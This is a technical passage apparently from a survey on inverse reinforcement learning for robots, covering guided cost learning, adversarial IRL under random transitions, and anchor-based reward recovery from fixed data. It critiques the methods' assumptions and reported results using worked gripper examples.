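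The formula exp(−c(τ))/Z assumes deterministic transitions. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) acknowledge this in a footnote to *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, whose main result is that guided cost learning is equivalent to a form of adversarial training. They add that random transitions change little, because the transition probabilities do not depend on θ and cancel from likelihood ratios. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) credits the deterministic assumption with extending maximum-entropy methods to high-dimensional observations.

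On a noisy robot, the cancellation means the weights should divide by only the policy's action probabilities, but Finn, Levine and Abbeel define q(τ) as the probability of the whole trajectory, including transitions. Dividing by q(τ) would give every possible outcome equal weight, however rare. In the earlier gamble between a safe payoff of 1 and a coin flip for ±3, this would raise the predicted share of risky choices from the trajectory model's 79% to 88%.

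Even with correct importance weights, guided cost learning gives too much probability to lucky outcomes, as the trajectory model does. A policy that minimises expected cost minus the entropy of its actions takes the gamble 27% of the time, as in the causal model, but the importance weights raise this to the trajectory model's 79%.

### Practising while the cost changes

Guided cost learning replaces the fixed sampling policy of relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a controller that keeps improving, to keep the importance weights more even. The arm first runs a few trials with its current controller. The learner adds these to all earlier trials and updates the cost function, and an optimizer then improves the controller slightly under the new cost.

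Many earlier methods solved for a new optimal policy after every change to the cost. Guided cost learning makes only one small policy improvement after each cost update, so the physical tasks below needed 75 to 130 trials per run of cost learning.

The trials come from a succession of controllers, so Finn and colleagues compute each trajectory's weight by dividing by its average probability under all of those controllers. They also need weights for the demonstrations in each batch, so they use a single Gaussian to approximate the unknown distribution that produced the demonstrations.

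Finn and colleagues checked these choices on a simulated point mass, using 40 demonstrations from known distributions. The full method roughly recovered the mean and variance of the trajectories. Without importance weights, it overestimated the variance, and without the entropy term, its trajectories had no variance at all. The full method's KL divergence from the true distribution was still 231 over 100 time steps, which they call very close. That averages 2.3 per step, the same divergence as shifting a one-dimensional Gaussian by about two standard deviations. They also compared trajectories rather than costs.

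### A linear model for every time step

To improve the controller, the optimizer must predict how a change in the motor torques will affect the arm. Finn and colleagues use a method from Levine and Abbeel (2014), in *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*. The controller has a separate linear rule for each time step, which sets the torques u from the state x and adds Gaussian noise. After each batch of trials, the optimizer fits an equally simple transition function for each time step by linear regression:

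x′ = Aₜx + Bₜu + constant + Gaussian noise.

It then approximates the cost as quadratic and works backwards from the last step to find the best linear controller for these dynamics and this cost. This method is the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard tool in control engineering.

The fitted dynamics are accurate only near the recorded trials, so the optimizer limits the KL divergence between the new and old controllers' trajectory distributions. It tightens or relaxes this limit based on how the actual improvement compares with the predicted improvement. This rule comes from *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search* (Levine, Wagener and Abbeel, 2015).

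With 32 state variables and seven torques, an ordinary regression would need about 40 trials per round. Levine and Abbeel reduce this number by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to transitions from all time steps and several recent rounds, and using it as a prior for each regression. They report that the prior cut the trials needed per round by a factor of 4 to 8.

If the importance weights use only action probabilities, the cost gradient can be computed without the fitted dynamics. A poor linear model then makes the trials less useful for learning, but does not directly bias the cost estimate.

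### Two assumptions about the shape of the cost

Finn and colleagues represent the cost as

c(x,u) = ‖M y(x) + b‖² + w‖u‖²,

where a neural network computes the features y(x), the learner fits M and b, and a fixed weight w penalises large torques. In the simulations, this gave between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters. Many such functions fit a few dozen demonstrations, so the researchers added two regularizers, or penalties that favour some functions over others. The first discourages abrupt changes in the cost's slope along a trajectory:

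Σ [(c(xₜ₊₁) − c(xₜ)) − (c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁))]².

The second is meant to make the cost fall steadily along each demonstration:

Σ [max(0, c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁) − 1)]².

As printed, the second formula penalizes the cost only when it rises by more than 1 per step, so the cost can stay flat or rise slowly without penalty. In simulated tests, the first regularizer improved performance in all four settings and the second in three. Without the first regularizer, the arm failed to insert a peg into a hole.

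The regularizers help select a usable cost, but they encode assumptions about the task rather than evidence about the demonstrator. Steady progress is a reasonable assumption for placing a plate in a rack, but less so for noisy tasks. If a demonstrator drops a block and goes back for it, a sensible cost may jump when the block falls, and both regularizers discourage that jump.

### Pegs, plates and almonds

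The three simulated tasks were steering around obstacles in two dimensions, reaching past obstacles with a three-joint arm, and inserting a peg into a hole 10 cm deep with a seven-joint arm. A policy trained on a known cost supplied 20 to 32 demonstrations per task. Guided cost learning generally handled harder tasks than relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning and another sampling method. Giving the older methods more samples did not generally help, because the extra samples came from the same fixed distribution. Although the researchers had written the true costs, they scored the methods by the arm's or peg's distance from its target and did not report the error in the learned costs.

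The physical tests used a PR2, a research robot with two arms. In one task, an arm had to place a plate gently in the correct slot of a dish rack. The researchers' hand-written cost function had made the arm move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. In the other task, the arm poured almonds into a cup that it could locate only through its camera. A separate network had learned to extract useful points from the images.

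People demonstrated both tasks by moving the arm by hand. The appendix lists 20 demonstrations for the plate and 30 for the almonds, while the main text gives 25 to 30 for both. A plate trial succeeded if the plate ended up unbroken in the correct slot. For pouring, the score was the percentage of 15 almonds that landed in the cup, averaged over two cup positions.

| Task and form of cost | Relative entropy method | Guided cost learning: controller trained with the cost | Guided cost learning: new controller trained on the finished cost |
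|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, no hidden layers | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The baseline used the same kind of neural network and at least as many samples for cost learning. Its samples came from a controller that roughly followed the average demonstration. The baseline does not learn a controller along with the cost, so it must train one on the finished cost. The fairer comparison for pouring is therefore 10% against 34%, a much smaller advantage than 10% against 84.7%.

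The last column shows results for the cost without the policy that helped train it. On the plate task, the cost worked, and the researchers could reuse it for different slots. On the pouring task, about 13 of the 15 almonds landed in the cup with the original controller, but only about five did with a new one. Finn and colleagues conclude that on complex tasks the learned cost tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggest that users can keep the policy and discard the cost.

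Training can correct errors in the learned cost function. If the function assigns too low a cost to a movement, the controller tries that movement, and the next update raises the cost. Once the function is frozen, a new controller can exploit any region with wrongly low cost that earlier trials never visited. The controller that scored 84.7% had also been trained on the cup positions used in the test.

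The method can therefore teach a physical arm to behave well without being given a transition model, but even the plate result shows only that the learned cost works for other slots in the same rack, with the same arm and dynamics. If that cost included the demonstrators' allowance for slipping, it could work for those slots and still fail with a better gripper.

### When a grasp holds or slips

The dynamics were unknown and involved contact, but Finn and colleagues did not set or measure a probability of failure in any of these tasks, or report how much outcomes varied when the arm repeated the same action. The plate was already in the gripper, so the arm could not miss a grasp. Pouring was probably noisier, since almonds can bounce, but averaging over 15 of them removes some of that noise.

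Contact can make outcomes unpredictable even when a robot seems to repeat the same motion. *Let's Push Things Forward* (2019), a survey of robot pushing, cites experiments in which results varied between pushes that were identical to within the precision of the sensors and actuators.

A single Gaussian describes such outcomes poorly if they fall into separate clusters. Suppose an arm drags a block towards a mark 10 cm away. The grasp holds 80% of the time, and the block reaches the mark. Otherwise the grasp slips at once and the block stays where it is. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 8 cm and a standard deviation of 4 cm, although the block never stops near 8 cm.

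Levine and Abbeel describe this averaging as an advantage. Their regression blends the dynamics on both sides of a sudden change in proportion to how often the trials visit each side, which gives the optimizer a smooth problem. If the cost is the squared distance from the mark, the Gaussian even gives the correct average cost, 20, because that average depends only on the mean and variance. The regression can also capture the fact that blocks travel further when the arm grips harder.

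For other costs, the optimizer relies on a quadratic approximation around a typical trajectory, which in this example may never occur. At each time step, the controller applies the same linear rule whether the arm is holding the block or has dropped it, even though going back for a dropped block may require a completely different movement. The mixture of Gaussians can represent holding and slipping as separate clusters, but the optimizer uses it only as a prior and still fits one linear model per time step.

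The evidence from physical robots is mixed. Levine and colleagues used this optimizer to teach a PR2 to stack tight-fitting toy bricks and screw caps onto bottles, so contact alone does not make it fail. Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues (2017) tested a closely related version on tasks with more abrupt changes in *Combining Model-Based and Model-Free Updates for Trajectory-Centric Reinforcement Learning*. In one task, a PR2 had to hit a puck into a goal 1.4 m away. The robot sometimes hit the puck, but in various directions and never towards the goal. In another, it inserted a power plug only 60% of the time.

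Chebotar and colleagues then added updates that use the measured costs of trials directly, to correct for errors in the linear models. With these updates, the robot hit the puck into the goal consistently and inserted the plug every time. The researchers had written the costs by hand, so the earlier failures came from the optimizer, not from reward learning. In guided cost learning, such failures would also affect the learned cost, because the learner would have few good trials to compare with the demonstrations.

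### Physical robots in 2025 and 2026

Han and colleagues say that little earlier work used inverse reinforcement learning with physical robots. Some recent uses of the maximum-entropy model differ greatly from noisy grasping. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies the model in a Jaco arm domain and calibrates its method with simulated demonstrators, sampling 10 demonstrations at a time from sets of 20. *TravSUITE* (2026) learns the cost of crossing different terrain. It compares the cells on an expert's path with those on the single best path under the current costs, instead of averaging over many possible paths. This update has no separate term for the chance of slipping.

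Han and colleagues come closer to guided cost learning because their arms also practise while the reward changes. Their policy has an entropy bonus, but they do not estimate Z, so they do not fit the 2008 likelihood. With 10 demonstrations, an arm pushed a block past a line in 100% of tests using the best saved version and 62% using the last. With 15 demonstrations, an arm put a mug on a plate in 55% and 35% of tests, respectively. The researchers chose the best version after seeing the test results, so the lower figures are a better guide to what a user could expect without such tests.

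The experiments did not control the probability of a failed grasp, but some grasps failed. In the first few minutes of training, the arm missed an object and carried on with the demonstrated movement. After about ten minutes, it had learned to try the grasp again without labelled examples of failure. This is evidence that the system can learn to recover from chance failures. It does not show that the reward accounts for them correctly, because the arm could also have learned to recover through its value function and planner.

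Their transfer test does not isolate the effect of the reward either. An arm trained to push a block one way learned to push it the opposite way in 20 minutes, compared with 50 minutes from scratch. But it kept its policy, value function and transition model as well as its reward, and all of them continued to change during the new training.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a learned reward more directly in *Beyond Pixels*, although their method is not maximum-entropy. From five demonstrations, they learned a short program that measures progress on a task, such as inserting a peg or unscrewing a bulb. On a physical Franka arm, they reused the same reward without retraining when object positions, camera viewpoints or the objects themselves changed. These changes test whether the reward still measures progress in a new setting, but not how it performs under a known change in the probability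 of failure.

Learning the program also required inferring less from the demonstrations than learning a reward from scratch would, because Xu and colleagues assume that the environment already gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They use the program only as a shaping potential to speed up learning. The success signal therefore defines the goal, and the demonstrations help the learner reach it.

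## Adversarial reward learning in noisy simulated locomotion

Guided cost learning is equivalent to a form of adversarial training in which a policy learns to produce behaviour that a classifier cannot tell apart from the expert's. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) turns this idea into a practical algorithm, AIRL, and tests it on simulated robots that run, swim and crawl. AIRL learns from the robot's own trials without estimating transition probabilities. Its classifier contains a separate reward term that engineers can extract and reuse, but the proof that this term matches the expert's reward covers only deterministic environments.

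### A reward inside a classifier

The classifier, or discriminator, takes a transition (s,a,s′) and outputs D, the probability that it came from the expert rather than the learner. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) uses the same adversarial training with an unrestricted discriminator. It yields a policy but no usable reward. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) point out in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that D converges to 0.5 for every state and action once the learner matches the expert. Rawat and Rust add that GAIL's training signal depends on how often the expert and the learner visit each state, and therefore on the dynamics they acted under.

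AIRL gives the discriminator a fixed form:

D = exp f(s,a,s′) / (exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s))

Here π is the learner's current policy, whose action probabilities are known, and f is a learned score. Rearranging gives log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s). The algorithm repeatedly collects transitions with the current policy, trains the discriminator to separate them from the expert's, and improves the policy using these log-odds as its reward. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximises the total score plus an entropy bonus, as the soft-optimal model requires.

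If the policy ends up matching the expert, the best discriminator answers one half everywhere, which means f = log π(a|s). That is the reward that copied the operator on wet concrete and failed on dry ground. Fu and colleagues therefore split the score into two learned functions:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The h terms have the form of potential-based reward shaping. Ideally, h converges to the expert's value function V and g to the true reward, so the engineer can keep g and discard h.

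An earlier design applied the discriminator to whole trajectories. When Fu and colleagues tried it on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it scored −671, compared with 1,840 for AIRL and 1,643 for GAIL. They also found that the learned reward can lose the signal it gave earlier policies, which makes it hard to optimise from scratch. Guided cost learning had a similar problem with pouring almonds. To reduce this loss, Fu and colleagues trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

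### What the recovery theorem assumes

The theorem says that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals V plus a constant. It has four conditions.

The true reward and g must depend only on the state. If g can also depend on the action, then g(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γh(s′) + h(s) fits the expert perfectly for any h. Fu and colleagues tested both versions in small random environments with 16 states. The state-only version recovered the true reward, while the version with actions recovered a shaped one and did only marginally better than a random policy under new transition probabilities. But a state-only reward cannot include a penalty for effort, and on HalfCheetah the state-only version scored only 892.

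Chains of links must also connect all the states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. A robot that must move to a neighbouring square of a chessboard at every step violates this condition, because white squares always lead to black ones and vice versa. The learner could then add about 10 to the reward of every black square and subtract about 10 from that of every white one without changing the robot's behaviour. If the robot later became able to stay still, this reward would give it a strong incentive to stay on a black square.

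The third condition is that training reaches the exact optimum. The fourth is that transitions are deterministic. Much of the derivation does not need this last condition. The formula for the log-odds holds in any environment, and so does the argument that f should equal log π. Determinism enters when the proof writes

log π(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

When transitions are random, the middle term is γE[V(s′)], which averages over possible next states, but the discriminator receives only the next state that occurred. Fu and colleagues say that f is then a single-sample estimate, and they do not extend the theorem to random transitions.

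Fu and colleagues' transfer tests changed the dynamics without making them random. In one, they learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" and used it to train an ant with two disabled legs. The disabled ant scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy copied from GAIL. This is good evidence that g can remain useful when the robot's body changes. The 16-state environments may have had random outcomes, since they drew the transition matrices at random. If so, the success there goes beyond what the theorem guarantees.

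### One sampled next state

As an example of what can go wrong, suppose a robot can either try to pick up an object or leave it on the table, after which the task ends. The reward is 5 if the robot is holding the object, 0 if it has dropped it and 2 if it left it alone. A grasp holds 80% of the time, so trying one earns a reward of 4 on average, and a soft-optimal expert tries it 88% of the time.

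When a learner already has the expert's policy, the correct reward and the correct values, its grasps slip as often as the expert's, so the discriminator should output a probability of one half for every transition. Instead, the discriminator's log-odds are +1 when a grasp holds and −4 when it slips, so it assigns successful grasps a 73% probability of coming from the expert and slips a 2% probability. Its average classification loss is 1.01, compared with 0.69 for a discriminator that always outputs one half.

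Training therefore moves away from the correct reward. The loss falls to 0.69 if holding and dropping the object both have a reward 2 higher than leaving it alone. This reward fits the expert's choices perfectly, but it gives a robot no incentive to avoid dropping things. With a worn gripper that holds only 20% of the time, the expert would attempt the grasp 27% of the time, but a robot using this reward would still attempt it 88% of the time.

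More data would not reduce this error, which comes from using one outcome in place of an average. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves a similar result for methods that minimise squared errors in the soft Bellman equation. Using one sampled next state adds γ² times the variance of V(s′) to the expected loss, and this term remains however large the data set is. Kang traces AIRL's problem to the trajectory model. The same model fitted the earlier gamble by making winning and losing equally attractive.

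### Replacing the sample with an average

Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Reward Shaping for Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments*, learn a transition function T̂ and use it to compute the missing average. They later revised the work and published it as *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their discriminator has the same form as AIRL's, but with the score

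f(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[φ(s′)] − φ(s),

where R is the learned reward, φ is the shaping function (AIRL's h), and the average is taken under T̂. In the grasping example, the correct reward now gives a grasp the score 4 − 4.13 = −0.13 whether or not it slips. This equals log π for that action, so the discriminator answers one half. The change replaces the trajectory model's treatment of chance with the causal model's.

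The correct reward now fits, but so do others. The expert's choices show only that 0.8 times the reward for holding plus 0.2 times the reward for dropping is 2 more than the reward for leaving the object. Rewards of 5, 0 and 2 for holding, dropping and leaving satisfy this equation, as do 4, 4 and 2. Kang shows that recovering even a state-only reward requires enough variety in the transition probabilities. If the expert could also use a two-handed grasp that holds 95% of the time, its choices would give a second equation, and the two equations would determine all three rewards up to a constant. This extra variety does not help Zhan and colleagues, because their R also takes the action as an input and can include any shaping term.

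AIRL's linking condition does not guarantee such variety. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) give a three-state example in which the middle state leads to each of the three with equal probability and the other two lead only to themselves. All the states are linked, but the reward is not determined. The example works if every action in the middle state has the same random effect. If each action led to a different state with certainty, Fu and colleagues' argument would still hold.

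Zhang and colleagues propose a different condition, on the rank of the transition matrix averaged over the expert's actions, but it is not sufficient either. If the robot's actions don't affect where it goes, the matrix can still have the required rank, but one cannot infer from the expert's choices which states it prefers.

### The training loop

Training starts with 1,000 or 10,000 steps under the initial policy, depending on the task, to give the transition model something to learn from. The model is an ensemble of seven neural networks that predict a Gaussian distribution over the next state. After this start, the algorithm repeats the following steps:

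1. The robot acts in the simulator, and the algorithm stores the transition.
2. The ensemble trains on the stored transitions by maximum likelihood, then generates short synthetic trajectories of four steps.
3. The discriminator trains to separate the expert's transitions from the robot's real ones, using the ensemble to compute the average in f.
4. The policy trains on a mixture of real and synthetic transitions, with the discriminator's log-odds as its reward. The share of synthetic data grows as training proceeds.

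For the last step, Zhan and colleagues use soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm with an entropy bonus. Zhang and colleagues argue against using soft actor-critic to learn transferable rewards with AIRL, because the learned reward then depends partly on the expert's policy, and therefore on the old dynamics. However, their proof assumes that the expert has no entropy bonus. Zhan and colleagues also trained their experts with soft actor-critic, so the objection is weaker here.

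On a physical robot, the Gaussians would blur the two outcomes of a grasp together, as with the dragged block, and φ may have learned nothing useful about the states in between.

### How much the error bound guarantees

An inaccurate transition model makes the average wrong and so distorts the reward. Zhan and colleagues bound this distortion. For any reward that explains the expert under the true transition function T, there is one that explains the expert under T̂ and differs from it by at most

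γ/(1−γ) · |S| · ε · R_max.

|S| is the number of states, ε the error of the transition model, and R_max the largest possible size of a reward. The proof writes both rewards with the same value function V, so that they differ only by γ Σ (T − T̂)V(s′). No value can exceed R_max/(1−γ), and each of the |S| terms contributes an error of at most ε.

With γ = 0.99 and 100 states, the bound is 9,900 · ε · R_max. Two rewards between −R_max and R_max differ by at most 2R_max, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0002. Estimating a slip probability of 0.2 with a standard error that small would take about 4 million attempts for each state and action. All the locomotion tests below have continuous states, so |S| is infinite and the bound is uninformative.

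Zhan and colleagues describe ε as a limit on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. If ε limits that distance for the whole next-state distribution, the bound can be tightened by replacing the factor |S| with 2. It then becomes informative at an error of about 0.01 and also covers continuous states.

Even so, the first theorem shows only that a suitable reward exists near the true one. The algorithm may find another reward that fits the expert equally well but is far from the true one. A second theorem bounds the difference between the expert's return in the real environment and the learned policy's return in the learned model, under the learned reward. A robot's owner would care more about how the learned policy performs in the real environment under the true reward.

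### Hoppers and runners in random noise

Zhan and colleagues tested the method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on two balancing tasks and three locomotion tasks. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 at each interaction step and gave the learner no information about it. The noise cut the expert's return on HalfCheetah from 13,499 to 1,567 or less.

They compared the method with GAIL, AIRL and discriminator actor-critic (DAC), a 2018 variant of GAIL that reuses old trials. The table gives returns under the true reward for the locomotion tasks, including the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d.

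| Task and demonstrations | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | DAC | Averaged shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, noisy, 10 | 1,786 | 1,267 | 2,092 | 1,000 | 2,408 |
| HalfCheetah, noisy, 10 | 1,567 | 369 | 464 | 10 | 889 |
| Walker2d, noisy, 10 | 3,109 | 1,263 | 1,171 | 101 | 2,509 |
| HalfCheetah, no noise, 1,000 | 13,499 | 3,503 | 3,238 | 10,102 | 6,510 |

The new method did best in all three noisy tests with 10 demonstrations. The evidence is strong for HalfCheetah and fairly strong for Walker2d, but weak for Hopper, where the method's scores had a standard deviation of 642. If that is the deviation across the five random seeds mentioned in the text, the method's lead of 316 over AIRL is only slightly larger than the lead's standard error of about 290. The settings and several captions list three seeds, which would make the standard error larger. With 1,000 demonstrations, the noisy results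 were much closer, and DAC was slightly ahead on Walker2d.

On the locomotion tasks, GAIL and AIRL trained for 10 million steps each, while DAC and the new method trained for 1 million each. This makes the new method's data efficiency more impressive, although GAIL and AIRL used a different policy optimiser, which cannot reuse old trials in the same way.

Every score is the highest from its run, and each locomotion run had about 100 evaluations. Taking the highest inflates the score of a method whose performance fluctuates. If a policy never changed and its evaluations were independent draws from a normal distribution, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. An engineer without access to the true reward could not tell which evaluation was best.

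It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from averaging over next states. Zhan and colleagues do not report the most direct test, which would run AIRL's sampled version and the averaged version with the same optimiser and no synthetic data. Without synthetic data, the averaged version scored 2,695 on noisy Hopper with 1,000 demonstrations, well above the 2,007 scored by DAC, which uses the same type of optimiser. But AIRL, which samples next states, scored 2,744 on the same task with ten times as many steps.

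On noise-free HalfCheetah, where averaging has nothing to correct, the new method performed far worse than DAC. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the ensemble could not capture the runner's complicated dynamics and that its errors compounded. A separate test on the noisy version supports this explanation, since larger networks had lower prediction error and led to higher returns. The gains were biggest when the smallest networks were enlarged. A learned model can therefore reduce performance if the robot is hard to predict but its actions rarely go wrong.

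### Better than the expert

On noisy Hopper, both AIRL and the new method scored higher than the expert they learned from, but this does not mean they recovered its reward especially well. The expert was not optimal, since its returns had a standard deviation of 803, and the learners' scores come from their best evaluations.

The task also rewards staying upright. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, and the true reward includes 1 point for every step it stays up. A learned reward that is positive at most steps will therefore teach the robot not to fall, even if the reward is otherwise wrong. DAC scored 1,000 with a standard deviation of only 5, probably because its hopper stood still for the full 1,000 steps of each episode. In HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early, no method beat the expert with 10 or 100 demonstrations.

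Zhan and colleagues used the true rewards to compute the returns but did not report how close the learned rewards came to them. Yu and colleagues measured the correlation between learned and true rewards for their multi-agent version of AIRL. A high correlation is direct evidence that the method recovered the true reward, though shaping alone may explain a low one. Zhan and colleagues also did not test whether a reward learned under one level of noise still works under another.

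Their last experiment comes closer to testing actions that fail. It used two Atari games with "sticky actions", meaning that the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The learner's only input was the screen, so they replaced the Gaussian ensemble with a recurrent model that can predict images. From ten demonstrations, the method scored 323 on Space Invaders, compared with 148 for a version of AIRL adapted to images and 446 for the expert. On Battle Zone, the corresponding scores were 14,400, 1,200 and 22,300. The recurrent model may account for some of this advantage, because the AIRL baseline had no learned transition function.

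## Recovering the reward from fixed data by classification and regression

Guided cost learning and adversarial reward learning need a robot that can keep practising. An engineer who has only a fixed set of recorded steps can still use the inversion formula from the first section, in which any function V gives a reward that fits the expert's policy:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

The learner needs the expert's own V to find the true reward, and one extra fact per state is enough to determine V. *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) takes that fact from an anchor action, whose reward the engineer already knows in every state. Its usual example is doing nothing, which has a reward of zero.

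### From policy to value to reward

Setting the anchor's reward to zero in the formula and rearranging gives

V(s) = −log π(anchor|s) + γ E[V(s′) | s, anchor].

The only unknown function left is V. The equation has the form of a Bellman equation for a robot that always takes the anchor action and earns −log π(anchor|s) at each step, so it has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. It also matches intuition, because an expert who rarely does nothing in a state must have something better to do there, which makes the state valuable.

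The whole method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state. Its output probabilities are the estimate of π(a|s).
2. Start with V = 0. For each recorded step where the expert took the anchor action, compute −log π(anchor|s) + γV(s′) from the next state in the recording. Fit a regression that predicts these numbers from s, use it as the new V, and repeat until V settles.
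3. Compute Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s).
4. Fit one more regression, over all recorded steps, that predicts V(s′) from s and a. Subtract γ times its prediction from Q(s,a) to get r(s,a).

Transition noise enters only in steps 2 and 4, and only through the average value of the next state. A least-squares regression estimates that average directly, so the learner never fits a transition function. This makes learning much easier for a robot with a camera, because the regression predicts a single number instead of a probability for every possible next image.

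AIRL's problem came from using one sampled next state in place of an average. Step 2 also uses one sample per step, but it keeps the V on the right-hand side fixed during each regression. Rawat and Rust explain that the scatter in V(s′) then adds the same amount to every candidate function's error, so it cannot change which one fits best.

The approach comes from economics, where researchers call such problems dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust credit a 1993 paper by Hotz and Miller with the step of recovering values from choice probabilities. Rust's 1987 model of when a bus company replaces its engines already set the reward of one option to zero.

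In the machine learning paper *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013) made an early attempt without an anchor. They assumed the reward was a weighted sum of known features and used regression on the recorded transitions to express Q in terms of the same weights. They then chose the weights that made the expert's actions most likely. Their two algorithms beat most competing methods, even those given the dynamics. However, they scored the resulting policies by lost value, which does little to show whether the weights were right.

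### A gripper with two states

Suppose an operator sorts blocks with a gripper that is either empty or holding a block. In both states the operator can wait, which is the anchor action. The operator can instead grasp when the gripper is empty, or put the block in a bin when the gripper is holding one. The discount factor is 0.9.

The gripper is empty in 1,000 of the recorded steps. The operator waits in 500 of these and attempts a grasp in the other 500, succeeding in 400. The gripper is full in another 500 steps. The operator waits in 100 of these, and the block slips out in 10 of those 100. In the other 400, the block goes into the bin.

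The operator waits half the time when the gripper is empty, and −log 0.5 = 0.69. Waiting leaves the gripper empty, so

V(empty) = 0.69 + 0.9 V(empty) = 6.93.

With a full gripper the operator waits 20% of the time, and −log 0.2 = 1.61. The block stays put in 90 of 100 waits, so

V(full) = 1.61 + 0.9 [0.9 V(full) + 0.1 V(empty)] = 11.75.

The Q-value of grasping is log 0.5 + 6.93 = 6.24. After a grasp, the next state's value averages 0.8 × 11.75 + 0.2 × 6.93 = 10.79. The reward for grasping is therefore 6.24 − 0.9 × 10.79 = −3.47. The same calculation for the bin gives 11.53 − 0.9 × 6.93 = 5.29. Grasping itself has a negative reward, and the operator does it to get the positive reward for the bin.

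With only two states, averaging the recorded values amounts to counting slips, so the learner has effectively estimated a transition function. The two approaches differ when there are too many states to count.

These figures also assume an entropy weight of 1. The weight cannot be estimated from the choices alone, and Geng and colleagues prove that with a zero-reward anchor, doubling the assumed weight doubles every recovered reward. This changes the reward's units but not the best policy, provided the entropy weight is scaled by the same factor.

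### Three rewards for one recording

Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous". If the true reward for waiting is −0.5 in both states, every recovered reward is 0.5 too high, which does no harm because adding a constant to all rewards changes no decision here. A mistake that varies between states is worse. Suppose the reward for waiting is 0 with an empty gripper but −1 with a block, because the motor strains. Redoing the calculation gives the second row below.

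The method in the third row needs no anchor. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* selects the reward that fits the policy and has the smallest average squared value over the states and actions the expert visits.

| Assumption | Wait, empty | Grasp | Wait, full | Bin | Predicted share of grasps if the gripper never missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting is always free | 0 | −3.47 | 0 | 5.29 | 63% |
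| Waiting with a block costs 1 | 0 | 0.32 | −1 | 0.03 | 49% |
| Smallest average square | −0.05 | 0.13 | −1.02 | 0.16 | 49% |

All three rewards reproduce the recorded behaviour exactly, with grasps on half of the empty-handed steps, but they have different implications for a more reliable gripper. In the first row, a full gripper is worth 4.8 more than an empty one, so grasping becomes more attractive as it becomes more reliable. In the second, a full gripper is worth 0.4 less, so grasping becomes slightly less attractive. The third row resembles the second only because of the numbers chosen here. Choosing a reward with a small average square is convenient, but there is no reason to expect an operator's actual reward to have one.

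Geng and colleagues tested their method with a wrong anchor. They made the true reward depend only on the state, but assumed that a random action had zero reward. AIRL, which assumes a state-only reward, recovered the reward more accurately than their method.

The anchor is unnecessary if the robot and its operating conditions will stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that if the dynamics and discount factor stay fixed, every reward that fits the expert gives the same difference in value between any two policies. So even log π(a|s) can serve as the reward for choosing between two controllers. The anchor matters when the dynamics change or when someone wants to interpret the reward as what the operator cares about.

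### Rare actions and the logarithm

The logarithm magnifies errors in small probabilities. If the expert takes an action 50% of the time and the classifier estimates 51%, the log is off by 0.02. If the expert takes it 2% of the time and the classifier estimates 1%, the log is off by 0.69.

For an ordinary action, this error affects only that action's own reward, but for the anchor it also enters V and, through V, the reward of every action. Suppose the operator waits 2% of the time when the gripper is full, and the recording has 100 full-gripper steps. Two waits would be typical, but one is almost as likely. With one wait, the estimated probability would be half the true value and V(full) would be 0.69/0.19 = 3.65 too high, even if the learner knew the slip rate exactly. The reward for the bin would then be 3.65 too high and the reward for grasping 2.63 too low. There is also a 13% chance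 of no waits, in which case the estimated probability is zero and its log is minus infinity.

Geng and colleagues and the later paper both suggest clipping, which means replacing very small probabilities with a fixed minimum. This keeps the log-probabilities finite but biases them. With a minimum of 1%, an action that the expert takes once in 1,000 steps gets a log-probability that is 2.3 too high.

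### Beyond a single anchor

The 2025 method, GenPQR, generalises the anchor. The engineer chooses weights μ(a|s) that sum to 1 in each state, and supplies the weighted average reward:

Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

Putting all the weight on one action gives the anchor again, and the action can now differ from state to state. Equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in each state average zero. GenPQR then solves

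Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[Σ μ(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)]

by repeated regression, and returns r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(a′|s) Q(s,a′) + g(s). This Q is a device for the calculation, not the expert's Q. It differs from the reward by an amount that depends only on the state. As before, the answer is the true reward only if the true reward satisfies the constraint.

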